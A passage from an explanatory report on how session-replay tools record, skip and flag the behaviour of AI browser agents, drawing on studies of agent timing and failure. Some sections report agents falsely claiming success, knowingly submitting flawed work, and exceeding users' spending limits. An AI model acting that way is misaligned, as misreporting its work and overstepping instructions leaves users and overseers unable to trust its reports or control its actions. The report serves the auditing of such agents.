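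The agents also entered text differently from people. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted it. Claude filled the field with a script, but typed when instructed to. For long text, Skyvern used a script for everything except the last 20 characters, which it typed. Among the agents that normally typed, the average gap between keystrokes was 1.39 milliseconds for Manus, 5.31 for Browser Use and 9.52 for Skyvern. People's gaps were far longer and varied far more.

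If we also count the time each key stayed down, Browser Use would need about three seconds to type a 200-character forum reply, and Manus about 11. A pasted reply appears all at once. A recording of a person typing, deleting and rephrasing a message can be informative, but an agent settles on the wording before the first character appears. Skyvern was a partial exception, because it repeatedly typed a text, deleted it and typed an equivalent one.

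The agents also scrolled in jumps. Skyvern and Manus often brought an element into view instantly, probably because they had located it in the DOM. These instant jumps leave hardly any record of what the agent looked at. Other agents, including Claude and Comet, moved down the page in short bursts, which suggests they were examining one screenful at a time, so their scrolling leaves a rough record of what they looked at.

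These differences were large enough for a program to tell the seven agents and the people apart almost perfectly from behaviour alone. It scored 0.999 on F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. When Wang and colleagues tested it on a task it had not trained on, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. The exact numbers will also change as companies update their agents. But agents have no practical need to wander with the mouse or type slowly, so the general pattern may last unless developers deliberately make them imitate people.

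### Which actions would a recorder count as input?

The last column of this table applies the early rrweb rule to the things agents do.

| What the agent does | What the recorder can log | Input under the rrweb rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a screenshot or reads the DOM | Nothing | No |
| Waits | Nothing, unless the page changes | No |
| Clicks | Pointer movement, press, release and click | Yes |
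| Types or pastes into a form field | One or more changes to the field | Yes |
| Fills a form field from a script | A change to the field | Yes |
| Writes in a rich-text editor that is not a form field | DOM changes | Probably not |
| Jumps to another part of the page | A scroll | Yes |
| Opens an address directly | A new page and a new snapshot | No |
| Calls another program or edits a file | Nothing | No |

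Most visible actions therefore count as activity, even when a script performs them, but the exceptions could still mislead a viewer. An agent that opens pages by URL and reads its answers from the text could finish a research task without producing any input events. Under the early rrweb rule, the player would then have no event to skip to and would play the whole recording at normal speed.

A new screenshot of the page can also matter as much as a click. Aggarwal and colleagues describe an agent that opened a "Save As" dialog and received a screenshot taken before the dialog had appeared. It took no further action until it requested another screenshot 5.8 seconds later, which showed the dialog. A log of input would include neither screenshot, only a slightly longer gap between actions.

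rrweb's *Guide* lists an optional label for changes to form fields, "userTriggeredOnInput", which is off by default. At first sight, this label might separate agents from people, or at least let a player ignore fields that the page updates by itself.

The label probably depends on a mark that browsers attach to every event. According to MDN Web Docs' Chinese reference page for web developers, *Event:isTrusted 属性*, the mark is true if a user's action generated the event and false if a script created or sent it. Browser Use sends its keystrokes through Chrome's remote-control interface, and the browser normally treats such events as real typing. Text that Claude enters from a script would normally get the opposite mark. One agent's text would then be labeled as the user's and the other's as a script's, even though a model chose both.

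The browser's mark can also be wrong. Nham (2025), in *Add an event that fires for user text input*, points out that when a script clicks a checkbox, the browser marks the click as untrusted, but the checkbox then fires an input event marked as trusted. A player that used the mark to ignore script-made changes could also classify an agent as idle while it fills in a form.

### How long do the pauses last?

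Whether a player skips an agent's pauses depends mostly on how long each step takes. The security company Akamai reported in 2026 that agents' sessions on websites often have gaps of two to three seconds with no mouse activity, which it attributes to the agent's "thinking". These gaps are too short to count as idle under either rrweb's ten-second rule or LiveSession's four-second rule.

Akamai's model for recognising agents sometimes mistook people for agents. The people it misclassified tended to open a page, click one link and leave. Short, direct visits by people and agents look much the same in a log, so a player could not reliably use timing alone to decide when to apply a different skipping rule for agents.

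Steps took longer in other measurements. In 2025, Abhyankar and colleagues found that Agent S2 used 50 steps and more than 40 minutes on one task, or about 48 seconds a step. Planning and reflection took 87% of Agent S2's time, while carrying out actions took 1.6%. In GTA1, planning and judging took 97% of the time and carrying out actions took 0.7%.

Agents have become much faster since then, but the share of time they spend on model calls and processing has not changed much. In September 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues timed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on its low reasoning setting, on 50 OSWorld tasks. The average task took 89.5 seconds, of which 75.7 went on model requests and the agent's own processing. Su and colleagues tested an agent that used the model MiMo-V2.6-Flash. Its tasks took 11 minutes on average, and about 70% of that time went on model calls.

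In the next table, the time per step is the average task time in *cua-speedrun* divided by the average number of steps. A step there can contain several actions, which the agent sends together. OSWorld 2.0 is a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

| Agent and reasoning setting | Benchmark | Time per task | Steps per task | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | OSWorld | 85.9 s | 14.0 | 6.1 s |
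| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | OSWorld | 127.1 s | 16.6 | 7.7 s |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | OSWorld | 89.5 s | 5.9 | 15.3 s |
| Kimi K3, max | OSWorld | 443.7 s | 11.7 | 37.9 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | OSWorld 2.0 | 1,386.7 s | 127.0 | 10.9 s |

Most of these tasks take place in desktop programs, where no web recorder would be running, but the same kind of loop drives an agent in a browser. If the averages carried over, the ten-second threshold would cause agents' sessions to be played back differently for reasons that have little to do with what happens in them. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra took almost the same time per task, but if every pause were of average length, the early rrweb player would play the Claude session at normal speed in 86 seconds and fast-forward through the Astra session in 30.

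Much of that difference comes from how the two agents group their actions. Astra sent more than three actions per step and Claude fewer than two, so Astra paused less often but for longer. Gemini 3.8 Flash, on the same setting, is below the threshold on one benchmark and above it on the other.

Steps can also take longer as a session goes on. Most agents send the model their whole history at every step, so the prompt grows and the model needs more time to process it. Abhyankar and colleagues found that late steps could take three times as long as early ones. If an agent's pauses grew steadily from five seconds to 15, the player would show the first half of the steps in full and speed through the pauses in the second half. A viewer might think the agent had started doing something different, when the main cause was a longer prompt.

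### Two runs under the ten-second rule

Two invented runs show the effect more exactly. One agent takes 100 steps of three seconds each, so its session lasts five minutes. Another takes 40 steps of 15 seconds each, so its session lasts ten minutes. The actions take almost no time, and the small differences at the start and end of a recording do not matter here.

| Player | 100 steps of 3 s | 40 steps of 15 s |
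|---|---|---|
| No skipping | 300 s | 600 s |
| Early rrweb at normal speed | 300 s | 200 s |
| Early rrweb at 2× | 150 s | 300 s |
| LiveSession's rule, leaving out idle time | 300 s | 160 s |
| Citrix's 30-second rule, leaving out idle time | 300 s | 600 s |

In the first run, no pause reaches ten seconds, so the early rrweb player skips nothing. In the second run, every pause lasts at least ten seconds, so the player shortens each one to five seconds and plays the ten minutes in 200 seconds.

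That saves time, but it doesn't single out any part of the session. In the checkout example, the rule picked out the two long gaps and left the shopper's actions at their natural pace. When every pause lasts 15 seconds, the rule treats them all alike, and only the instant of each action plays at its natural pace. The result is the same as playing the entire recording at triple speed.

Choosing a faster playback speed can make the second run take longer to watch. At 2× speed, the early rrweb player's threshold doubles to 20 seconds, so the 15-second pauses no longer count as inactive. Each pause then takes 7.5 seconds to play, and the total viewing time rises from 200 seconds to 300.

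Suppose the agent in the second run is booking a flight. At step 12 it closes a cookie banner. At step 31 it reaches the payment page, finds that the fare has risen from $240 to $310, and decides to pay. The model works for 15 seconds before each click, and the player shows each pause in five seconds. In a run with three-second steps, the player would show both pauses in full. In both runs, the rule treats the routine pause before closing the banner the same as the pause in which the agent decides to spend an extra $70.

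A rule based on unusually long pauses might do a little better. It could compare each pause with the agent's typical pause instead of a fixed number of seconds. But a pause's length depends partly on how long the prompt has grown, the fixed waits and the number of actions in the step, and there seems to be no published evidence that an agent pauses longer before important decisions.

### What can change while the model is working?

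The page does not always stay still. Su and colleagues measured how often an agent acted on a screen that had changed since its last screenshot, in a way that made the chosen action invalid. With MiMo-V2.6-Flash in the ordinary loop, this happened on 17.4% of steps in 100 OSWorld tasks. On another 9.6%, the agent had taken its screenshot before the page finished reacting to the previous action. (Some steps may have had both problems.)

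One example is a colour-matching game. The agent chose a cyan square, but the squares changed places during the 5.8 seconds the model took to produce the click. The click would have landed on orange if monitoring software had not cancelled it. In another example, the model had been working on one server's alarm for about a second when another server on the dashboard turned red.

Changes like these can fall inside an idle stretch, as the bank's notice did in the checkout example. If the squares rotated during a 15-second pause, the player would show the rotation at triple speed. A viewer who missed it would see the agent look for cyan and click on orange, and would probably blame the model's vision, when the actual cause was a page change that happened while the agent was not observing the page.

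Many screen changes between screenshots do no harm. When Su and colleagues added a small model to monitor the screen during those gaps, the share of outdated actions on OSWorld fell by half, but the success rate rose only from 66.3% to 68.0%. On 49 web tasks with constantly changing pages, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2%. That gain is uncertain, because a second set of runs with the ordinary fixed wait scored only 33.3%.

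Part of the pause after a click can also be useful even when nothing seems to be happening, because it may give the program time to react before the agent's next screenshot. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster connection between agent and computer that removed nearly all of the fixed wait. GPT-6 Astra's average time per task then rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds, partly because it kept receiving screenshots taken before the program had reacted.

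The monitoring experiments suggest that counting screen changes as activity, as Citrix does, would be too crude a remedy for pages that change often. One version used only pixel differences to decide when to interrupt the agent, cancel an action or take a new screenshot, and it solved 30.6% of the changing web tasks. The version with the trained model solved 44.2%. That model detects, for example, whether a dialog has appeared, whether the page is still loading, and whether the element the agent is about to click is still there.

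A replay player could run similar checks on each pause and slow down only when the result mattered. Nobody appears to have tested this in a player. It would probably be easier than monitoring a live agent, because the player can use the rest of the recording to find what the agent clicked next.

### Is it safe to skip the pauses if the reasoning is available elsewhere?

There is a good argument for skipping an agent's pauses anyway. When a person stops to think, the length of the pause may be the only evidence of the thought in the recording. But an agent often leaves a trace, which is a log of its observations, model outputs and actions. If a viewer can read in the trace why the agent accepted the higher fare, watching a motionless payment page for 15 seconds adds nothing.

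The measurements of time per step strengthen this argument. Skipping an agent's long pause loses less information than skipping an equally long pause by a person, because the agent's may reflect a long prompt or a waiting time set by the developer, while the person's may be a sign of doubt. Some replay players for agents show the model's reasoning or actions beside the recording.

The argument works only for viewers who have the trace. The company that runs the agent usually has it, but the owner of a website the agent visits does not. The site's session replay product records the agent like any other visitor, capturing only what happened on the page. An online shop that wants to know why an agent abandoned a purchase cannot read the agent's reasoning, and its replay may show only a few instantaneous clicks and a lot of skipped time.

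Even with a trace, the player has to keep changes that happened during the pause, because the model's reasoning describes the screenshot it received. If the squares changed places afterwards, the trace would give a sensible explanation for clicking cyan, and only the recording would show that the square had moved. A viewer needs to see both the screenshot the model worked from and the page as it was when the model clicked. If they match, skipping the time between them is fairly safe, though a message could still have appeared and vanished in between.

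Reading the reasoning also takes longer than the pause. GPT-6 Astra generated about 270 tokens (fragments of words) per step in the *cua-speedrun* tests. If all of that were available as ordinary English, it would come to about 200 words, which a typical reader would need about 50 seconds to read. The pause lasts 15 seconds at normal speed and five with skipping on. Text that scrolls past in time with the recording would therefore be of little use, and the viewer would need to be able to stop at each step. A developer could use the signal rrweb's player sends at the start of a skip to stop playback and display the text.

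## Do the marks and rankings point to an agent's mistakes?

A viewer who skips an agent's pauses has to rely on the markers and the order of the session list to find the steps worth examining. Relying on them assumes that visitors behave differently when something goes wrong, that faults leave a technical trace, and that eventful sessions should be reviewed first. Agents go wrong in different ways from people, so each assumption needs testing again.

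No published study appears to have run a replay product's signals on agent sessions in which people had labelled the mistakes. Wang and colleagues logged the right kind of input, but their seven agents completed all the tasks, so there were no failures to compare it with. In the closest study, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts reviewed 1,302 runs by web agents and labelled each for success, unwanted side effects and repetition. Someone could repeat those tasks with a session recorder running and count how many failed runs got a marker. For now, the only test available is to apply the vendors' rules to what other studies have found about how agents behave and fail.

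### What would set each signal off?

| Signal | What an agent would have to do | Would it point to a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Rage click | Send several clicks at once or, under Sentry's rule, retry an unresponsive element every few seconds | Sometimes, but most rules miss slow retries |
| Dead click | Click something that does not respond | Often, at any speed |
| Error click | Click just before a script error | It points to a fault in the page, as it does for people |
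| Thrashed cursor | Move the pointer erratically | Hardly ever, because agents tend to jump straight to the target |
| U-turn | Open a page and go back within a few seconds | Depends on the agent's speed |
| Excessive scrolling | Scroll much more than the average visitor | Sometimes, but long pages also need scrolling |
| Failed request or script error | Use a part of the site that is broken | Only if the fault affects the task |

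The signals that depend on speed transfer worst to agents. A person clicks quickly out of impatience, but an agent's pace has other causes. An agent buying the five tins of paint might send all four clicks on the "+" button in a single step, and Datadog's rule would flag them as a rage click, as it did for the shopper. A stuck agent that takes a new screenshot before each attempt would usually click too slowly to trigger the rule.

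U-turns have a similar problem. An agent that takes three seconds per step can open a product, look at one screenshot and go back within Hotjar's seven-second limit, which counts as a U-turn even if rejecting the product was sensible. An agent that takes 15 seconds per step could open and reject the same product twenty times, and Hotjar would record no U-turns.

Datadog generates its frustration signals only from mouse clicks, so an agent that keeps pressing Enter on a form that won't submit would not produce any.

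Noibu's *AI Agents Are Shopping Your Store*, a blog post from a company that records sessions on shopping sites, lists fewer rage clicks and less cursor wandering among the typical traits of agent sessions. The post gives no data, but its claim fits how Wang and colleagues' agents moved the pointer. If the claim is right, site owners who compare frustration rates could conclude that agents are having an easier time than people, even on a page where the agents keep failing.

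### Ten clicks on a dead button

Suppose an agent clicks the broken "Apply" button from the earlier example, takes a screenshot, sees that the page hasn't changed and clicks again. It clicks ten times in all, three seconds apart. The table shows what several rules would record for this agent and for a slower one that clicks every 15 seconds.

| Rule | Ten clicks, 3 s apart | Ten clicks, 15 s apart |
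|---|---|---|
| PostHog rage click: 3 clicks, each within 1 s of the last | Nothing | Nothing |
| Datadog rage click: more than 3 clicks within 1 s | Nothing | Nothing |
| Sentry rage click: 3 clicks within 7 s and no response | A rage click | Nothing |
| Dead click: no response to a click | 10 dead clicks | 10 dead clicks |

LaunchDarkly, another replay vendor, tells developers to test its rage-click signal by clicking five or more times within two seconds, so the agent would also click far too slowly to trigger that signal. Sentry's rule works for the faster agent because the clicks at zero, three and six seconds all fall within its seven-second window. A rule that checks whether the page responded to each click marks all ten clicks at either speed, whether a person or an agent made them.

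Even the dead-click rule can miss a dead click if the agent does something sensible between attempts. If the agent clicks, sees no change and scrolls down three seconds later to look for an error message, Sentry's rule counts the scroll as the button's response. An agent that takes 15 seconds per step would scroll too late to hide the dead click.

Clicks on a button that the page has formally disabled are harder to detect. Lù and colleagues' example of an agent stuck in a cycle is one that repeatedly clicks a disabled button. Browsers normally don't send a click event from such a button, so a recorder that relies on click events might log nothing, however often the agent tries.

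### Mistakes that leave no mark

An agent can also use every control correctly and still do the wrong thing. In one example from Lù and colleagues, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote in its reasoning that this was the right one. A replay would show a click and a page change, just as it would for the correct product. If the agent then bought the wrong product, the form would work and the shop would record a normal sale.

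A recording also looks normal when the agent ignores one of the user's conditions. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested six agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites in *An Illusion of Progress?*, with at least two people judging each run. OpenAI's Operator did best, completing 61% of tasks. Of its errors, 57.7% involved applying the wrong filter or sorting option, or leaving out a necessary one, and it often missed limits on numbers and dates. Newer agents are much better, but their recordings have the same problem. If the user's limit is $80 and the agent sets the price filter to $100, the filter responds and the results change as usual. The recorder doesn't have the user's instruction, so none of its rules can detect the mistake.

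A misread figure leaves even less evidence. The recorder doesn't log which part of a screenshot the model used or what number it read there. If the agent copies the wrong number into a form, the replay may show that number, but a viewer would have to check it against the source to find the error.

When an agent reports success too early, the report usually goes to the user in a separate window, where the site's recorder can't log it. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. It put the right cereal in the cart, told the user it had found it, and stopped. To the shop, this looks like any abandoned cart. The timeline would lack a marker for a completed purchase, but that points to a mistake only if the viewer knows the agent was supposed to buy something.

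False reports of success are common among failures:

- *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), which tested a system of agents working in parallel, found that 111 of its 125 failed tasks ended with a report of success.
- *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) sorted 3,037 failures by nine browser agents. Among agents that read pages as text, 75% of failures were "belief failures", in which the agent usually stopped although the task wasn't done.
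- *CURA* (2026), which presents an alarm system for computer-use agents, checked 331 claims that a task was complete and found 64 of them wrong.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that agents may notice something is wrong with their work and submit it anyway.

### How do researchers find the step where a run went wrong?

A marker is most useful if it takes the viewer to the mistake that caused the failure. Finding that mistake is difficult even for people with the full trace. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned failure into success, assuming the later steps were adjusted to match. If there are several, they take the earliest. Their dataset, Who&When, has 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, some of which browse the web.

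Three experts labelled the logs, marking the responsible agent, the step and the reason, and noting any doubts. They then discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed, and checked one another's work. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes a log, and each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. In the one hand-designed system, the agent that operated the browser made the most decisive errors. The best automatic method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the exact step in only 14.2%.

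*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on where in a run agents make mistakes. The study covers 2,518 runs in software engineering, science and computer use, although "computer use" here means typing commands in a terminal. Two annotators separately looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake only if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task.

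First mistakes were spread widely through the runs, so a player couldn't find them by jumping to a fixed point such as the last few steps. The last step looked correct in 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs. About 43% of failed runs had no single turning point because the failure built up gradually.

The kind of mistake matters even more for markers, because the events that a rule can detect most easily tend to come after the mistake that caused them. Rahman and colleagues used AI models to sort 6,967 labelled mistakes into fresh errors and consequences of earlier ones. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and repeated steps, were the largest group, but only 35% of them were fresh errors, compared with 69% of reasoning mistakes. A viewer who jumps to the first dead click or failed request may therefore need to work backwards to find the original mistake.

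In *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two people traced 204 failed agent runs on the OSWorld benchmark, which uses ordinary desktop programs, back to the earliest step that introduced a new error. Before discussing their labels, they chose the same step in 85.8% of runs.

| Source of the first error | Runs | Share | Likely trace in a session recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reasoning and control, such as a wrong plan or forgotten condition | 110 | 54% | Usually none |
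| Perception, such as misread text | 36 | 18% | Usually none |
| Grounding and interaction, such as clicking the wrong element | 25 | 12% | A dead click if the element doesn't respond |
| The system or environment | 13 | 6% | Possibly an error or slow request |
| Other | 20 | 10% | Unknown |

The last column is inferred, because nobody ran a web recorder during these tasks. Even if every interaction and system error left a mark, the two groups would account for only 19% of the runs. Some planning errors lead to visible loops later, but a mark at the loop would show the consequence of the error rather than the error itself.

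In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) located agents' errors on websites without human labels. They built ten websites that kept a hidden record of each meaningful action, such as applying a filter or opening an item. They compared successful and failed runs on the same task and found the last point the runs had in common. When a failed run took a wrong turn there, the most common first move was to open the wrong item's page, which made up between 33% and 79% of wrong turns for most agents. When an agent finished too early, it had most often skipped opening an item or moving to another page to check the alternatives.

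This method takes few resources, but a different route isn't always a mistake. The researchers had also planted near-identical items that differed only on their detail pages, which probably made wrong-item errors more common than on a normal site. Still, an agent could realistically buy the wrong item this way, and opening the wrong page would produce the same page-change icon as opening the right one.

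Other studies support the idea that the decisive error may not stand out. In one case in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), a program scored steps by how abnormal they were and gave its highest score to a later error, which was more consequential than the first. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in long runs, and the best succeeded in 32.3% of terminal runs and 26.8% of software runs. Those models were given the agent's thoughts, actions and results, so a replay rule that uses only clicks and page changes is unlikely to do better.

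### The case for loops, backtracking and failed requests

Many agents fail in ways that a recorder could log. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) provides the most useful figures. Its annotators assigned a main cause to each of 102 failed runs by GPT 5.5 on a benchmark of web tasks. The next table adds the replay signal that each kind of failure might trigger, but the audit did not test these links.

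| Main cause | Runs | Signal that might fire |
|---|---|---|
| Scrolling back and forth | 32 | Excessive scrolling |
| Unfinished exploration | 13 | None |
| Premature answer | 13 | None |
| Invalid action format | 9 | None, if the action never reaches the page |
| Incomplete form or edit | 8 | None |
| Exact repetition of an action | 7 | Dead click, if the action is a click without a response |
| Wrong value or entity | 6 | None |
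| Click that changed nothing | 4 | Dead click |
| Repeated searches | 3 | None |
| Unsupported guess | 3 | None |
| Navigation loop | 2 | U-turn, if the agent is fast enough |
| Other | 2 | Unknown |

Repetition or unproductive clicking caused 48 of the 102 failures, so looking for signs of trouble in an agent's behaviour is useful. But the standard signals match that behaviour poorly. Dead clicks and U-turns could catch at most 13 of the failures. Excessive scrolling might catch another 32, but only if the agent scrolled far enough beyond the average for Clarity to flag the session.

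Weaker agents repeat themselves even more. *BrowserForge* (2026) examined 100 runs of a small web agent and classed 71 of them as unproductive repetition, including 22 with three or more returns to the previous page and 20 that ended in at least five scrolls in a row. In the browser tasks with controlled interventions, repeating the same action accounted for 72% and 63% of failures for two of the three agents that worked only from the visual interface.

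Repetition can also be a strong sign that a run will fail. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counted a step as repeated if the agent had already taken the same action in the same situation at least twice. Across three sets of tasks, none of them in a browser, 159 runs contained such a step, and 135 of those runs failed. Lù and colleagues found that AI models could recognise repetition fairly well. When a judge based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged a run as repetitive, the experts agreed 82.8% of the time, and it flagged 94.9% of the repetitive runs. When it flagged unwanted side effects, the experts agreed only 14% of the time.

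A rule for detecting loops still has to separate useless repetition from necessary repetition. *CURA* tested a rule that looked for a sequence of three actions recurring at least three times over more than 40 steps, with few new actions near the end. The rule agreed with human reviewers on 12 of 15 long runs, but it flagged an agent that was properly formatting table cells one at a time and missed agents that kept switching between different wrong approaches. *iOSWorld* (2026) found that a simpler rule, three nearly identical actions in a row, flagged too much harmless scrolling by leading agents. The simpler rule was reliable for a weaker model because that model's loops were obvious; one run had 38 identical swipes in a row.

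In *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), 51% of 1,294 successful runs included at least one loop or departure from the expected path. A loop marker is therefore better treated as a reason to review a run than as proof that it failed.

There is less evidence about failed requests, but marking them should work as well for agents as for people, because a server's error code doesn't depend on who sent the request. In the *BrowserForge* sample, websites blocked the agent in 9% of runs, with messages such as "access denied" or a test to prove it was human. These blocks may produce error codes, but the site's recorder might not be running on the page that displays the block.

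Agents may be able to fix the errors that leave a clear trace. Rahman and colleagues found that agents usually noticed a mistake only after the environment reported an error. Without an error report, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. Software agents, which get error messages and test results, still solved 72% of the tasks in which they had made a mistake, compared with 19% for terminal agents. If websites work the same way, some error markers will show problems the agent went on to fix, and the mistakes that ruin a task will be more common where there are no markers.

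### Does an activity score put the right runs first?

Suppose two agents are told to buy black shoes in size 42 for no more than $80. The first opens 12 pages, scrolls up and down the results, clicks a broken filter four times and gives up after 60 actions. The second completes the order in nine actions but pays $95. Any score that rises with clicks, page visits and errors will rank the first run far above the second. The first run may be useful to the shop because it reveals a broken filter. But the second agent exceeded the customer's spending limit, and its session looks like an unusually efficient purchase.

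Minimum lengths could remove the second run. An agent that pastes its text and jumps between buttons might not reach the ten seconds of activity that PostHog's AI scanners require. If a score also counts pointer movement, agents will tend to rank below people who did the same task.

Some evidence supports putting long runs first. Xue and colleagues found that three of their six agents, including the two most successful, took nearly twice as many steps on failed tasks as on successful ones, mainly because of repeated actions and unexpected pop-ups. *CURA* also found that agents' claims of success became less reliable as runs got longer. A viewer choosing from a mixed list would therefore probably find more failures near the top than in a random sample.

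Task difficulty explains part of that link. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports that coding agents' failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than their successful ones, but harder tasks led to longer runs whether or not the agent succeeded. According to *Failure as a Process* (2026), an analysis of 9,374 coding runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção found that successful runs were longer once they controlled for difficulty. Good agents take extra steps to gather information and check their work, and an activity score can't distinguish those steps from floundering.

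The direction may also depend on the kind of work. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) counted how often agents returned to an earlier stage of a task. Failed coding runs contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as many of these loops as successful ones, but on web and phone tasks, successful runs had more. On GUI-Odyssey, a set of tasks that involve moving between apps, successful runs averaged 12.0 loops and failed runs averaged 9.1. Going back to the search results to compare another product counts as a loop by this definition, and some of Chung and colleagues' agents chose the wrong item because they skipped that comparison.

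A company that runs the same task many times could avoid some of these problems by comparing the lengths of the runs and checking the unusually short ones as well as the long ones. A shop that agents visit can't easily do this because it doesn't know what each agent's user asked for.

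## What do replay tools built for agents keep, drop and add?

Several vendors now offer replay tools to companies that run their own agents. Owners of the websites that agents visit still depend on ordinary analytics products, some of which now have filters for agent traffic.

### Why Browserbase gave up on DOM replay

Browserbase rents out cloud browsers, mostly to agent developers. It used to record sessions with rrweb, because DOM recordings are cheap to store and need no video encoding. Browserbase says replay became the weakest part of its product. Customers tried it, got confused and stopped trusting it.

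Some of the failures were easy to see. When a page embedded other pages in frames, and those frames contained further frames, large sections of the page could be missing from the replay. Canvas elements, video players and shadow DOM (parts of a page that its developers isolate from the rest) replayed unreliably or not at all. Browserbase's *Session recording (rrweb)* adds that some sites, such as OpenTable, may block DOM replay, and that the recording captures only the primary tab.

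The less visible failures did more damage. A replay opened days later could load current data, so a weather widget might show that day's forecast instead of the one shown during the session. If an agent booked a flight from an embedded table that listed the fare as $240, and the replay reloaded the table and showed $310, the developer would think the agent had misread the price.

### Recording only when the screen changes

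Browserbase's release note *Session Recordings* dates the replacement to January 15, 2026. The new system records a screencast, in four stages:

1. Chrome's remote-control interface, the Chrome DevTools Protocol, takes a picture of the visible part of a tab whenever it "meaningfully changes". If nothing changes for ten seconds, it takes no pictures.
2. Each picture gets a timestamp and leaves the browser at once as a PNG file. PNG files are large but quick to produce, which leaves more of the processor for the agent's work.
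3. Other machines turn the pictures into video in ten-second segments. They work in parallel, so with enough machines a six-hour session is ready about as soon as a six-minute one.
4. The encoding software treats every segment as if it started at zero, so Browserbase overwrites the times in each file to make the segments join up.

The system records up to ten tabs on one shared timeline. A viewer can switch tabs without losing their place and see what was happening in a background tab while the agent worked in another tab.

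Under this design, a change in the pixels counts as activity, even without input. In the checkout example, the bank's notice would produce a new picture when it appeared and another when it vanished, although the shopper was away. An agent's 15-second pause would produce no new pictures once the page had stopped changing, but it would produce one if the coloured squares then changed places.

Shortening the gaps between pictures would therefore be a good way to skip inactivity. The viewer would miss no recorded change, only the sense of how long the agent had waited. Browserbase's old sample code for rrweb's player turned on inactivity skipping, but the company documents no such feature for its current player, only pausing, moving along the timeline and four speeds from 0.5× to 4×.

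A skipping rule like this would have the same weakness as Citrix's, since a spinner changes the screen constantly. Browserbase does not explain what makes a change meaningful. The screencast also shows only the visible part of the page, so it can miss text further down that an agent acts on after reading the DOM. A DOM recording would contain that text.

Browserbase reports that people replay about 8% of sessions. That is nearly 50 times PostHog's figure of one in 600, but the two are hard to compare because Browserbase doesn't give a period or define a replay. Its customers are also often debugging their own software, which is a stronger reason to open a recording than curiosity about a stranger's visit. Even at 8%, encoding every session in full would be wasteful. The new system can encode the first 30 seconds in advance and the rest only if somebody watches, though viewers who jump ahead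 have a short wait.

### The tools that still use rrweb

Cloudflare chose rrweb for Browser Run, its cloud browser service, because the recordings are light and easy to inspect. Cloudflare's *Session recording* lists the usual gaps, including canvas elements, frames from other domains, and video and audio playback. Each tab has its own recording, which the viewer selects from a menu. Developers can fetch a tab's network requests, but they do so through an API. Cloudflare still labelled the feature a beta in September 2026.

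Cloudflare also masks the contents of every input field by default, which can hide an agent's mistakes. For example, if the user's limit is $80 and the agent types $100 into a price filter, the replay won't show the $100.

Browserless, another cloud browser company, masks more selectively. It hides passwords, email addresses and phone numbers but leaves names and search terms readable so that developers can debug forms. It also hides anything that looks like a card number, including any value with seven or more digits. A viewer could check the price filter but not whether the agent had misread an eight-digit invoice number. The Browserless player shows events, console messages and network requests on a timeline.

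Hyperbrowser records with rrweb by default and can make an MP4 video as well, which it recommends for sharing with people who aren't engineers.

*Browser Session Recording*, from the open-source agent platform OpenHands, gives the agent separate tools to start and stop recording, and the sample prompt specifies when to use them. This is convenient for debugging but unreliable for auditing, because an agent that skips the instruction to start leaves no recording. The sample program stores the model's messages in a separate list, so a developer has to match them to the replay.

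OpenHands and Hyperbrowser both direct developers to rrweb's standard player, and Cloudflare's recordings work in it too. The player's current version still has a switch for skipping inactive time. Turning it on applies an idle rule written for people, which affects agents' pauses in the ways described earlier.

### Video and screenshots

Kernel, which also rents out cloud browsers, chose video for its replays from the start. Its *Introducing Browser Session Replays for Web Agents* argues that tools like rrweb often miss transitions and anything the browser draws without changing the DOM.

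Kernel's servers have no graphics processors, and when the company tried recording video at 1080p, the browsers slowed down and the replays dropped frames. Kernel then fixed the resolution and capped the frame rate. It normally suspends idle browsers, but the video encoder could not handle being paused, so a browser now stays on while it is recording.

Kernel's replay documentation covers starting, stopping, listing and downloading replays, but doesn't mention markers or idle skipping. Developers choose which parts of a run to record, and Kernel suggests adding screenshots and logs to their own traces at important points.

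Upstash's *Recordings* describes a video recorder that, like Browserbase's, measures activity by what happens on the screen. It ends the recording after three minutes without any activity. In the checkout example, the bank's notice would keep the recorder running through the four-minute wait. Without the notice, the recording would end at about 4:50, a minute before the shopper came back. Few agents wait three minutes for a model, but an agent could easily wait that long for a person's approval. The only events Upstash marks are switches between tabs.

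Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, replaces video with screenshots. *Monitor computer use*, part of Microsoft's preview documentation, describes a session replay in which the viewer steps through the screenshots and sees the type, coordinates and time of each action. This removes all the idle time, but also anything that happened between two screenshots. The summary gives the average time per action and the number of times the agent asked a person for help. These requests for help could be a useful sign of trouble, and no web recorder would log them.

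### Lists of actions beside the recording

AWS's *Session Recording and Replay* describes the player in Amazon's AgentCore service. Beside the recording are panels for:

- pages visited, with the time spent on each
- actions such as clicks, scrolls and form entries
- the DOM of each page
- console messages and network requests
- events from the Chrome DevTools Protocol, with their parameters and results

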